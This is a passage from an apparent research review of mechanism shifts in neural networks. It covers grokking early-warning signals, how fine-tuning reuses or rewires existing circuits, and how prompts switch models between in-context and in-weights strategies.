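Mehendale and Chopra tested a Fourier measure of how closely a neuron's weights follow a single wave. It is 0.5 for a neuron tuned to one frequency and about 0.02 to 0.03 for unstructured weights. They set an alarm to go off when the measure rose three standard deviations above its average over a baseline period at the start of training. In networks without attention, the alarm came before the transition in 15 of 15 runs, but it also went off in 5 of 5 networks trained on random answers, where there is no rule to learn. In nearly every run that generalised, it went off at the first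 measurement after the baseline period, however long that period was, so the lead time depended mostly on the baseline length the experimenters chose.

The size of the gradient, which reflects how strongly the training data pushes on the weights, did better. With a baseline of 5,000 steps, it gave early warning in all 15 runs and raised no false alarms. With a baseline of 2,500 steps, it also raised an alarm in all five random-answer networks. Mehendale and Chopra regard the 5,000-step result as exploratory because, of the 63 combinations of measure, baseline and threshold they tried, it was the only one without an error.

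Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, used only the network's outputs. They recorded the probabilities it gave to the right answers on 100 training examples, fitted a linear model to how those probabilities changed over a short window, and raised an alarm when the fit was poor twice in a row. The method had an AUROC of about 0.93. At the chosen threshold, it detected four of five transitions and gave false alarms in six of twelve other runs. With the same threshold, it detected none on another set of seeds. Still, the results suggest that a network's confidence on training examples can show some trace of the transition, even though its accuracy on them no longer changes.

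*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measured how well the network's internal representations separate the possible answers. The measure is the average squared distance between the centres of different answer classes, divided by the average squared distance of examples from their own class's centre. An alarm set at 2.5 times the ratio's baseline went off before the grokking transition in all eight runs, each with a different seed.

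| Signal | Early alarms in runs that generalised | Alarms in runs that did not | Typical lead (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier measure, no attention (Mehendale and Chopra) | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 7,500 |
| Fourier measure, transformer (Mehendale and Chopra) | 14 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5,250 |
| Gradient size, 5,000-step baseline (Mehendale and Chopra) | 15 of 15 | 0 of 5 | 2,500 |
| Gradient size, 2,500-step baseline (Mehendale and Chopra) | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 9,000 |
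| Misfit of output probabilities (Wang and colleagues) | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| Class separation (Golwala) | 8 of 8 | None tested | 950 |

Each lead in the table ends when test accuracy reaches 95% or 99%, but accuracy may start to rise well before that. In five of Golwala's runs, accuracy on unseen examples was between 7% and 99% 200 steps after the alarm, while chance accuracy was about 1%. Computing the class-separation ratio also requires labelled examples outside the training set, and a developer who has those can measure the loss on them instead.

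Some of the false alarms may be correct detections of an internal change. Four of the seven transformers that never reached 95% accuracy ended between 8% and 13%, well above chance, so a general circuit may have been forming when their training stopped. This explanation doesn't apply to the networks trained on random answers.

Longer leads can be misleading too. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the *commutator defect*, which is the distance between the weights produced by training on two batches in one order and in the opposite order, scaled by the sizes of the steps. On a task of translating short commands into actions, an alarm based on this defect went off before grokking in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, with leads of 800 to 112,000 steps. But the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700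 to 115,000, so the long leads were mainly due to late grokking. In Xu's earlier work on modular arithmetic, the measured curvature also grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok. Such growth exceeds the tenfold rise the alarm requires, so only its other requirement, a minimum absolute value, could prevent a false alarm.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested detectors more strictly, on 466 grokking runs that included changes to the training procedure. One forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, 60% of the delay before generalisation. It failed when Howe altered the training so that weight size no longer tracked the transition. This change disturbed the measurements that had suppressed false alarms. A simpler probe without them still gave thousands of steps of warning but was prone to false alarms on networks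 that resembled ones about to generalise. Adding a condition based on prior knowledge of how weight size affects grokking preserved a median warning of 12,400 steps. Thresholds fitted on one type of task did not transfer to the other.

### What a snapshot at the transition misses

A network keeps changing after its test accuracy rises. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) tracked the *effective rank* of the embedding, which is roughly the number of directions the embedding matrix substantially uses. Two networks without attention, trained under slightly different limits on the size of their weights, had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at the transition, but about 42 and 12 respectively after long further training. Anyone examining them only at the transition would have thought them nearly alike. In the networks without attention that fully generalised, the effective rank at the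 transition was three to five times its final value, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

A network's effective rank can fall late in training without the network learning a new computation. Mehendale and Chopra counted how many directions of a weight matrix a network needs to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values. In their transformers, that number fell from 27–53 before the transition to 9–14 afterwards, about when the memorised components disappeared. In their main networks, which had no attention, effective rank also fell late in training, but the outputs still depended on at least 122 of 128 directions. Effective rank fell in these networks because the effective learning rate made the largest directions grow.

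Even when a network changes which neurons it uses, its algorithm may stay the same. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) used different learning rules to train networks to add modulo 31. Every rule that produced grokking led to the same Fourier-based algorithm. Under standard training, however, the outgoing weights of a 256-neuron layer were as concentrated as if they were spread equally over 154 neurons. A rule that gave every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised that number to 254. Applying this rule to a network that had already grokked spread its weights over more neurons while test accuracy stayed above 95%. A circuit search would probably find more neurons afterwards, although the network still adds in the same way.

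Very long training can also undo the generalisation. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network for ten million steps, without weight decay, to recognise handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and later fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this *anti-grokking* and also report it in a transformer trained on modular addition. The digit network still generalised partly, since chance for ten digits is 10%, although they describe the fall as a return to chance.

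Unlike ungrokking, anti-grokking happens without a change in the training data. The circuit efficiency theory doesn't predict it, because that theory relies on weight decay. In an earlier control experiment with weight decay, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) found that test accuracy dipped only slightly and then plateaued. A developer who used weight decay might therefore never see the collapse.

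Prakash and Martin propose a warning sign that needs no data. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix and compare its spectrum with the one that random entries would produce. Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so any remaining outlier must come from unusual values, such as a few very large weights. The number of these outliers rose as test accuracy collapsed. Several measures that had tracked the original transition, including the size of the weights, did not identify the collapse. A signal that detects one mechanism shift may therefore miss the next one in the same network.

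### Grokking in language models

The evidence that large language models grok during pretraining, their initial training on large amounts of text, is thin. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports that generalisation emerged well after memorisation in a model with 7 billion parameters. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. As the model generalised, the routes for different inputs became more similar and more consistent. The study covers only one model. The routes also show which sub-networks were active but not what they computed, so the result is consistent with a move from memorised answers to a shared procedure but does not establish it.

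*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that researchers have produced grokking outside algorithmic tasks only by starting with greatly enlarged weights, and that networks trained without this change generalise in the ordinary way. The pretraining result would be an exception if it holds up in other models.

There is better evidence that parts of a mechanism form in language models before the behaviour appears. Howe studied the pair of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. In 30 small transformers trained on an artificial language, the head in this pair that carries information about the previous token formed a median of 975 steps before the model could continue repeated sequences. It also formed first in public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. But when Howe designed a language in which knowing the previous token was useful in itself,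 the head formed in all ten models that could not learn the full behaviour, so treating it as a warning of that behaviour gave a false alarm each time. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well removed the false alarms. In these experiments the model gains a new ability, so its outputs change too. The results show that a known component can give advance notice of a new ability, but they are little evidence about a familiar task passing from one mechanism to another.

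Such a change might not produce a visible jump in a large model's accuracy. Varma and colleagues argue that the transition in modular addition is sharp because no circuits lie between the memorising kind and the general kind. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds. A language model could then replace one mechanism with another gradually, and its accuracy curve would not show when to inspect its internals.

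## Does fine-tuning install new computation or reuse the old?

Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on narrower data, such as arithmetic problems or sample conversations. Researchers who have compared models before and after fine-tuning give three different answers. It may strengthen a circuit the model already has, add a small amount of computation on top of existing abilities, or change the connections between components.

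People usually fine-tune a model to change its outputs, so most of these studies don't record a mechanism shift in the strict sense. The few comparisons in which the outputs stay nearly the same are the most relevant to a familiar task.

### The same circuit, strengthened

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how Llama-7B, an open-weight language model, keeps track of objects. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", where the correct next word is "apple". Llama-7B gets 66% of these prompts right, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, gets 67%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, get 82%, although their fine-tuning had nothing to do with boxes. FLoat's fine-tuning changed all the weights. Goat's developers froze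 the original weights and trained a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of extra weights that adds a correction to the original ones.

In the base model, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group appears to gather information around the earlier mention of the box. The second finds the right object's position in the list, and the third carries that position to the end of the prompt. The fourth uses the position to attend to the object and copies it into the answer. To test this account, the team took the outputs of the position heads from a prompt asking about its third box and inserted them into one asking about its first. The model then tended to name the third object in the second prompt's list.

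They next ablated every attention head outside the 72 in each model. Faithfulness, measured as the fraction of the full model's accuracy that remained, was 0.97 for Vicuna, 0.89 for Goat and 0.88 for FLoat. Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. Vicuna is the closest of the three to a model that does a familiar task with unchanged outputs. Its old circuit still accounts for nearly all of its accuracy, but this doesn't rule out a second mechanism for the same task.

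A new search in Goat found 175 heads. Counted group by group, this larger circuit includes 54 of the original 72, so Prakash and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing it as roughly containing the old one. The added heads may not be new to the task. When only Goat's 175 heads were kept active in the untuned Llama-7B, accuracy rose from the full model's 66% to 77%. The 72-head circuit scores 66% under the same treatment. This suggests that the extra heads could already help before fine-tuning, and that other heads in the base model pushed it toward wrong answers.

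To find out which step had improved, the team introduced *cross-model activation patching*, which keeps the prompt the same and moves values between two models:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt, but replace the outputs of the same heads with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the base model finish the calculation with its own weights, and check the answer.
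4. Repeat this over many prompts and compare the accuracy with that of each unmodified model.

Replacing the base model's outputs in the fourth group, which fetches the object, with those of the fine-tuned models raised its accuracy to the full level of Goat and FLoat. Replacing the outputs of the third group, which carries the position, also raised accuracy considerably. The method could easily have failed, since fine-tuning might have given the two models different internal formats, so its success is evidence that the base model can still use the fine-tuned model's activations.

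The result shows less clearly where the improvement began. The fourth group comes last in the circuit, so its outputs in Goat already reflect any improvement in the earlier groups. Patching those outputs would reproduce Goat's accuracy even if fine-tuning had not changed the fourth group's own weights. Copying the weights of its heads instead of their outputs could show whether the improvement began there or earlier.

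### A thin layer over old abilities

In the box experiments, the fine-tuned model performs better and still has the old circuit. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, found cases where a model seems to have lost an ability but still has most of the mechanism for it. They call the computation that fine-tuning adds a *wrapper*. If f is the original computation and g is the wrapper, the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)) on input x.

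In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked about the letter a and 0.1% about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings in which b often or always appeared exactly once more than a. The model could get those strings right by counting a (f) and adding one (g). After fine-tuning, it did well only on strings with this pattern.

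Jain's team looked for the old ability in three ways:

- They deleted neurons chosen to improve performance on the old task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each training step), deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a and damaged performance on the new task.
- They trained linear probes on the model's activations, which could still recover the count of a.
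- They used *reverse fine-tuning*, which trains the model on the original task again and measures how quickly performance returns.

Reverse fine-tuning is the least decisive of these tests in the shortcut case. The model needed about 3,000 steps to count *a* perfectly again, compared with 4,500 for a model that had originally learned to count *b*. When the first round of training had included *b* more often, recovery took only 100 to 1,000 steps. Even fast relearning shows only that the weights are close to a solution. The deletion test is more direct because it restores the old behaviour without further training.

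The team repeated the test on language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. With one of the three fine-tuning methods, the share of stories with twists rose from 12% to 56% in the first 30 steps of retraining. A control model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12% but reached only 31%. After 3,000 steps the two models were close, at 75% and 81%.

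These results depend on a low learning rate. In transformers with weights compiled from a written program, fine-tuning at a low learning rate left attention on the old letter. A higher rate changed the attention pattern, but only when the model could not use the old count as a shortcut on the training data.

A wrapper is nearly the opposite of a mechanism shift: the behaviour changes while most of the old computation continues.

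Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium, but without a compact wrapper. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one, here the non-toxic one, more likely relative to the other. On 1,199 prompts that tend to draw out abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

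To see what had changed, they treated each MLP layer as a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Here x is the residual stream, and σ is a function that passes large positive values and brings negative ones close to zero. Neuron i activates when x points along its key vector kᵢ, and then adds its value vector vᵢ to the stream. The team found value vectors that make insults and swear words more likely. DPO barely changed these vectors. Every set of weights the team compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between its versions before and after training.

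The toxic neurons were less active after DPO because earlier layers had moved the residual stream away from the toxic neurons' key vectors. Most of this movement came from neurons that were inactive on these prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron has a small negative activation instead of zero. Suppose the activation is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's value vector by −0.02 along some direction. The neuron's output then moves by +0.002 along that direction. A thousand such neurons together move the stream by 2, though no single weight has changed much.

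Lee's team reversed DPO's reduction in toxicity by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. A tenfold increase is a strong intervention, so the result shows that the toxic vectors still work, but not that the model has returned to its original computation.

Both studies found that fine-tuning can hide an ability without deleting it, but they differ on whether the change is concentrated in a few neurons or spread through the network. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the change spreads because preference training penalizes departures from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

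### New connections between old components

The third answer comes from tasks that the base model does badly. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematical problem. Its accuracy rose from 18% to about 80% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 16% to as much as 93% on continuing number sequences.

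At each of several checkpoints, they estimated how much every connection between two components affected the answer, and kept the top 5%. These connections are the *edges* of the circuit, and the components they join are its *nodes*. An edge enters or leaves the circuit because one component's output comes to matter more or less to another, not because a physical connection appears or disappears.

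They defined the change rate as

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (number changed between checkpoints t and t+1) / (number in the initial circuit) × 100%

and calculated it separately for nodes and edges over n steps between checkpoints. For example, if a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 300, 200 and 100 edges change over three steps, the rate is the average of 30%, 20% and 10%, or 20%. In the three tasks the team highlights, the rate for edges was two to three times the rate for nodes. Edges changed most in the middle layers, new nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and the early layers stayed much the same. The researchers also found more change in edges than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other adapter methods, and in two larger models.

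Part of this gap comes from how nodes and edges are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so edges can change while the list of nodes stays the same. The measure also counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and later returns, as an edge close to the 5% cutoff might. Random errors in the ranking can therefore look like rewiring. They are unlikely to explain all of the measured change, because it became smaller as accuracy levelled off, and there is no obvious reason why random errors would shrink at the same time.

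A second round of training gives better evidence that the changes matter. Wang and colleagues gave larger adapters either to the five layers where edges had changed most or to five random layers. Choosing by edge change improved accuracy on all five kinds of problem, by between 0.5 and 10.5 percentage points, so the larger adapters were apparently more useful in the layers that had changed most. But the method can identify those layers only after a completed fine-tuning run, not from a map of the base model alone.

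Some fine-tuning methods first locate the components responsible for a task and then train only those. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, argue that components located in the current model are a poor guide to the model that further training will produce. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, report that when a task is new to the model, the neurons identified beforehand differ drastically from those that govern the tuned model. They instead fine-tune briefly on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate, then extrapolate from the small weight changes to estimate which neurons will matter later.

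### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

The training method may affect how much of the old circuit survives. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to reproduce example answers, while *reinforcement learning* has the model produce its own answers and makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions.

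One study searched a base model and two trained versions of it, one supervised and one trained by reinforcement learning, for the attention heads that carry the answers to chemistry questions. It then counted how many of the base model's heads remained in each trained model. At low accuracy on the new task, the two methods retained similar shares. At the highest accuracy, reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more. In a separate comparison over two passes through the data, the supervised model's share fell to 63.5% and then 59.0%, while the reinforcement-learning model's share fell to 69.8% and then rose to 72.5%. For the final circuits, the study reports shares of about 52% for the supervised model and 68% for the reinforcement-learning model.

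These circuits are large, so much of their overlap could occur by chance. The base circuit contains 297 heads, or 51.6% of all heads in the model. The supervised model's circuit contains about 46% of all heads, so a random selection of that size would include about 46% of the base circuit. The supervised circuit includes 52%, which is only slightly more. The reinforcement-learning model's circuit includes 68%, compared with about 51% expected by chance. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage, though about five points of it arise because its circuit is larger.

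The evidence is also limited to one model and only its attention heads. According to the method description, reinforcement learning started from the supervised model. If so, the study compares stopping after supervised training with continuing into reinforcement learning, and the extra retention means that heads returned to the circuit. A second search on the base model would show how many heads enter or leave the circuit by chance.

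The reinforcement-learning model's outputs differed more from the base model's than the supervised model's did, yet it kept more of the original circuit. Its training also included no explicit penalty for departing from the base model, so such a penalty can't be the only thing that preserves old circuits, whatever role it played in the GPT-2 experiment.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied models that abandon a correct answer when the prompt contains a cue towards a wrong one, such as "I think the answer is B." Many people attribute this to *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. Gupta's team took attention heads that seemed responsible and reset their outputs to the values from the same question without the cue. In three of the five models they tested, resetting eight heads reversed between 69% and 92% of the switched answers,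 while resetting random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. The same few heads were involved in the response to four different kinds of cue.

The base models already had the habit. Earlier comparisons could miss this if they prompted both models in chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. Four of the six base models could hardly answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to give up. In chat format, post-training seemed to add the habit in four models, but in plain text, which both base and post-trained models can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

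Fine-tuning the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 200 general examples of an assistant's replies was enough to make it follow misleading cues in chat format, although none of the examples contained such a cue. It followed them at least as often as a model fine-tuned from the same base on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight attention heads identified in a different fine-tuned version of Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switched answers. The small dataset apparently made an existing circuit active in a new format.

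The final stage of reinforcement learning then made cues more effective in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues used a method related to cross-model activation patching. They gave the checkpoints from before and after this stage the same prompt and swapped their attention patterns in six middle layers. In two models, the swap moved each checkpoint between 61% and 73% of the way to the other's response to the cue. In an initial control, swapping random sets of layers moved one of the models just as far, but those sets included a layer with an important head from the circuit. In a second set of controls that avoided such layers, the swap moved responses less than 30% of the way.

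This study also ran the weight-copying test that would help settle the question about boxes. Copying the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the fine-tuned model barely changed how often it followed cues. Post-training therefore seems to work mainly by changing the inputs to these heads, at least in multiple-choice tests. However, the study did not copy all of the heads' weights, and the circuit plays only a modest part in free-form answers.

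### Whether the answers conflict

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of the box study to how well the base model could already do the task. On their account, fine-tuning can improve a circuit that already works, but has to build more of one when the model mostly fails. This is plausible, but the studies also use different models, tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of initial ability.

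Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) made a more controlled comparison of tasks in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and uses only earlier text. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Developers can make one by training an ordinary model further, which changes the model much more than most fine-tuning does. Kong's team compared two diffusion models with the ordinary models they were made from, and analysed only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly. The study therefore fits the definition of a mechanism shift more closely than most, although the diffusion models' prompts also contained blanks.

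They used four tasks. Two can usually be solved from the earlier text: naming the right person in a sentence like the one about Mary and John, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt. The other two depend on the whole sequence: combining given numbers to reach a target, and filling in a missing phrase. For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The table shows the number of shared edges, calculated from their overlap scores, and the average layer where the important computation takes place.

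| Task | Shared edges, Qwen pair | Shared edges, LLaMA pair | Average layer, Qwen pair | Average layer, LLaMA pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person | 324 | 162 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 102 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Reaching a target number | 16 | 62 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | 367 | 35 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The change in depth supports their conclusion that reorganisation depends on the task. In both pairs, the two tasks that need the whole sequence moved about nine to twelve layers earlier, while the others moved much less. The shared edges support the conclusion less clearly, since in the Qwen pair the missing-phrase task kept more edges than naming the person did. High initial accuracy did not ensure that a task kept its edges either. Naming the person lost most of its top edges even though both models in each pair were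 good at it.

The same result can look like preservation or replacement depending on the unit counted and the formula used. Kong and colleagues report overlap as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in either circuit. Applied to the heads in the box study, that formula gives 54 / (72 + 175 − 54) = 0.28, even though the 54 shared heads make up 75% of the old circuit. Counting edges is stricter than counting components, because an edge can survive only if the components at both ends do. If each component had an independent 75% chance of remaining, only 56% of edges would keep both ends.

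Even a large change in edges can leave a recognisable mechanism in place. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) repeatedly removed the least important edges from a model and trained an adapter to reproduce the original model's outputs using the remaining edges. The procedure kept a cut only if task accuracy and performance on ordinary text stayed within set limits. On average, the resulting circuits had about an eighth as many edges as those found by the best search of the unchanged model. Without adapter training, the same procedure found larger circuits in 29 of 32 cases, so the small circuits depended on changes to the weights. Yet on the task of naming the right person, 17 of the 24 remaining heads had roles that earlier researchers had documented. Training had concentrated the task in part of a known mechanism while keeping the outputs close to the original model's.

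The amount and kind of training also matter. Low learning rates preserved the old computation in the counting experiments, and the gap between supervised and reinforcement training appeared only at high accuracy on the new task. A late stage of ordinary training can have a large effect too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracked the circuit for naming the right person in OLMo-2-1B. A measure of how much the task depended on that circuit was between 50% and 70% for most of the first training stage, but fell to between 9% and 13% after another 51 billion tokens of selected text at a falling learning rate. Accuracy on the task also changed, so this is not a clean case of a mechanism shift. The drop could mean that the model had gained backup routes or that the search no longer found the right components.

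A single model can also fit all three answers. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec, a cybersecurity model with the same architecture, on classifying commands in PowerShell, a scripting language. Both models used the same early detector and the same late layer to combine the evidence. In the security model, the late heads' computation was concentrated in a smaller set, and different heads dominated. Its MLP layers also added new associations between particular PowerShell terms and the decision to block a command. Fine-tuning therefore kept the overall route but changed the roles of individual heads and the terms that trigger a block.

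## Can the prompt alone change which mechanism is used?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, as fine-tuning does, but it may still determine which parts of the model produce the answer. Suppose a prompt gives two French words with their translations, "chat: cat" and "chien: dog", then ends with "chat:". A language model can recall "cat" from what it learned about French during training, or copy it from the first example. Researchers call the first *in-weights learning*, which means answering from knowledge stored in the weights, and the second *in-context learning*, which means picking up an answer or a task from the prompt.

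If someone swaps the two translations in the prompt, recall still gives "cat" but copying gives "dog", so you can tell from the output which strategy the model used. With the correct translations, both strategies give "cat", so a switch between them is a mechanism shift in the strict sense. Most experiments use prompts on which the strategies give different answers, since those are easier to score. These experiments can show that one set of weights holds both strategies, but not which one the model uses when both are right.

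### Induction heads and function vectors

An *induction head* is the later of the two attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. It finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models.

Copying can't solve every such task. After "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the answer is "slow", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to identify the task from the examples and apply it to a new word. A *function vector* is a compact internal summary of a task like this one. Researchers build it by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for the same task, then summing the averages. When they add the vector to the residual stream on a prompt whose examples are useless, the model usually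 still performs the task.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave every head in 12 language models two scores. For the induction score, they fed the model 50 random tokens twice and measured how strongly the head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that came after that same token in the first copy. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's ten examples, replaced the head's output with its average on unshuffled prompts, and measured how much the model's score for the right answer rose.

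The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different heads. Seven of the 12 models had no overlap, and the rest had 5% to 15%. But the scores are correlated, so Yin and Steinhardt also ablated each kind of head while leaving the top heads of the other kind intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy on tasks given by examples, while ablating induction heads lowered it about as little as ablating random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

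The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on tasks of this type, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing keeps the result from being circular, but it doesn't remove that advantage. Induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads on another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. A model therefore seems to use different heads for different uses of the prompt, even though its weights stay the same.

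A head can also change roles during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier, but no head changed from function-vector to induction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also suggest that these heads may do both jobs, with the induction score falling as their attention becomes more varied.

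### Switching between copying and recall with one token

The clearest evidence that a prompt can switch a model between copying and recall comes from networks built for the purpose. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used these networks as a case with two known mechanisms, to check a method they mainly used to compare circuits for rare and common tokens. Each prompt contains a cue, six different random tokens, and a query that repeats one of the six.

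Suppose the six tokens are k r b t m z and the query is b. Under cue A, the right answer is t, the token that followed b. Under cue B, the network has to ignore the six tokens and give b's partner, say w, from a fixed table that it memorised during training. Two prompts can be identical except for the cue.

Makou's team trained ten four-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and seven learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. The team then ablated either all the attention heads or all the MLPs in three of the four layers, replacing their outputs with averages. In six of the seven networks, ablating attention cut accuracy on copying by at least 50 percentage points and changed accuracy on the table by no more than 10, while ablating the MLPs did the reverse. One of the six gave these accuracies:

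| Components ablated | Cue A (copy from the prompt) | Cue B (use the memorised table) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention heads | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| MLPs | 0.99 | 0.20 |

The seventh network also used attention for the memorised table. So networks that learn the same two rules from the same kind of data don't always separate them into different types of component.

A circuit search in the six networks agreed with the ablations. Circuits for copying had 73 to 91 edges, and circuits for the table had 29 to 47. Circuits found under different cues shared 21% of their combined edges, compared with 79% for repeated searches under the same cue and 14% expected from the circuits' sizes alone. A circuit found under one cue gave the right answer on only 58% of prompts with the other cue, where guessing between the two rules' answers would have scored 50%.

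The ablations are especially convincing because the team chose the component groups in advance and ran the test before searching for circuits. But changing the cue also changes the right answer, so an evaluator could detect the switch from the outputs. A stricter test would use prompts in which b is followed by w, so that both rules give w and changing the cue could change only the mechanism. Makou's prompts don't include this case because they never contain the table's answer.

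The networks are also tiny, and their training rewarded switching. Ortu and others (2024) found that in pretrained models, mechanisms for recalling a fact compete with mechanisms for following a contrary statement in the prompt. Makou and colleagues cite this work and acknowledge that success on their small networks doesn't show that their method would detect such natural competition.

### Training data that both strategies solve

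In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) designed training data on which memory and the prompt always give the same answer. Each sequence shows eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight show the same character as the ninth, so the network can copy the label from one of them. Each character keeps its label throughout training, so the network can also memorise which label goes with which character.

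The team used altered test sequences to tell the strategies apart. One set replaced the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each sequence, so the model could find the answer only in the prompt. Another included no example of the character to be labeled, so the model had to rely on memory. Accuracy on the first set rose early in training and then declined, while accuracy on the second slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. The decline did not appear in an earlier study with the same settings because training stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning reached its peak.

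Making the model deeper didn't prevent the decline, but using more characters slowed it. A penalty on large weights seemed to stop it. As in grokking, the penalty favoured the more general strategy, which here is the one that works with unfamiliar labels.

Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues reproduced the decline in a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using only two labelled images per prompt (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). They found that the later strategy is a hybrid, which they call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. The network has memorised which label belongs to each character, but it can give that label only if the label appears somewhere in the prompt.

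They measured the balance between the strategies by swapping labels. If training always paired character X with 24 and Y with 25, a test prompt would pair X with 25 and Y with 24, then ask for X's label. In-context learning gives 25 and the hybrid gives 24. Answers that followed the prompt became common early in training and later disappeared. Between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network had both strategies, so the same weights could match characters to arbitrary new labels and also choose the right label when the prompt contained no matching character.

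The switch took place almost entirely in the first layer. While in-context learning dominated, first-layer heads attended to the previous token, so the position of each label carried information about the character it belonged to. An induction head in the second layer could use this to find the matching character and copy its label. Later, the first-layer heads attended to the current token instead. The second-layer heads still copied a label from the prompt, but they selected it by its memorised link to the character.

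Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different checkpoints. Putting the final second layer into earlier versions of the network changed their behaviour little, except at the very start of training. When they combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones, the network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint. Checking only that the induction heads were still present would have missed the change of strategy.

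Both strategies give the same right answer on ordinary training sequences, so the change is a mechanism shift in the strict sense if it also occurs on those sequences. It very probably does, because whether a first-layer head attends to the previous position or its own has little to do with whether the labels in a prompt match the memorised ones. However, this shift occurs between checkpoints, not between prompts given to one checkpoint.

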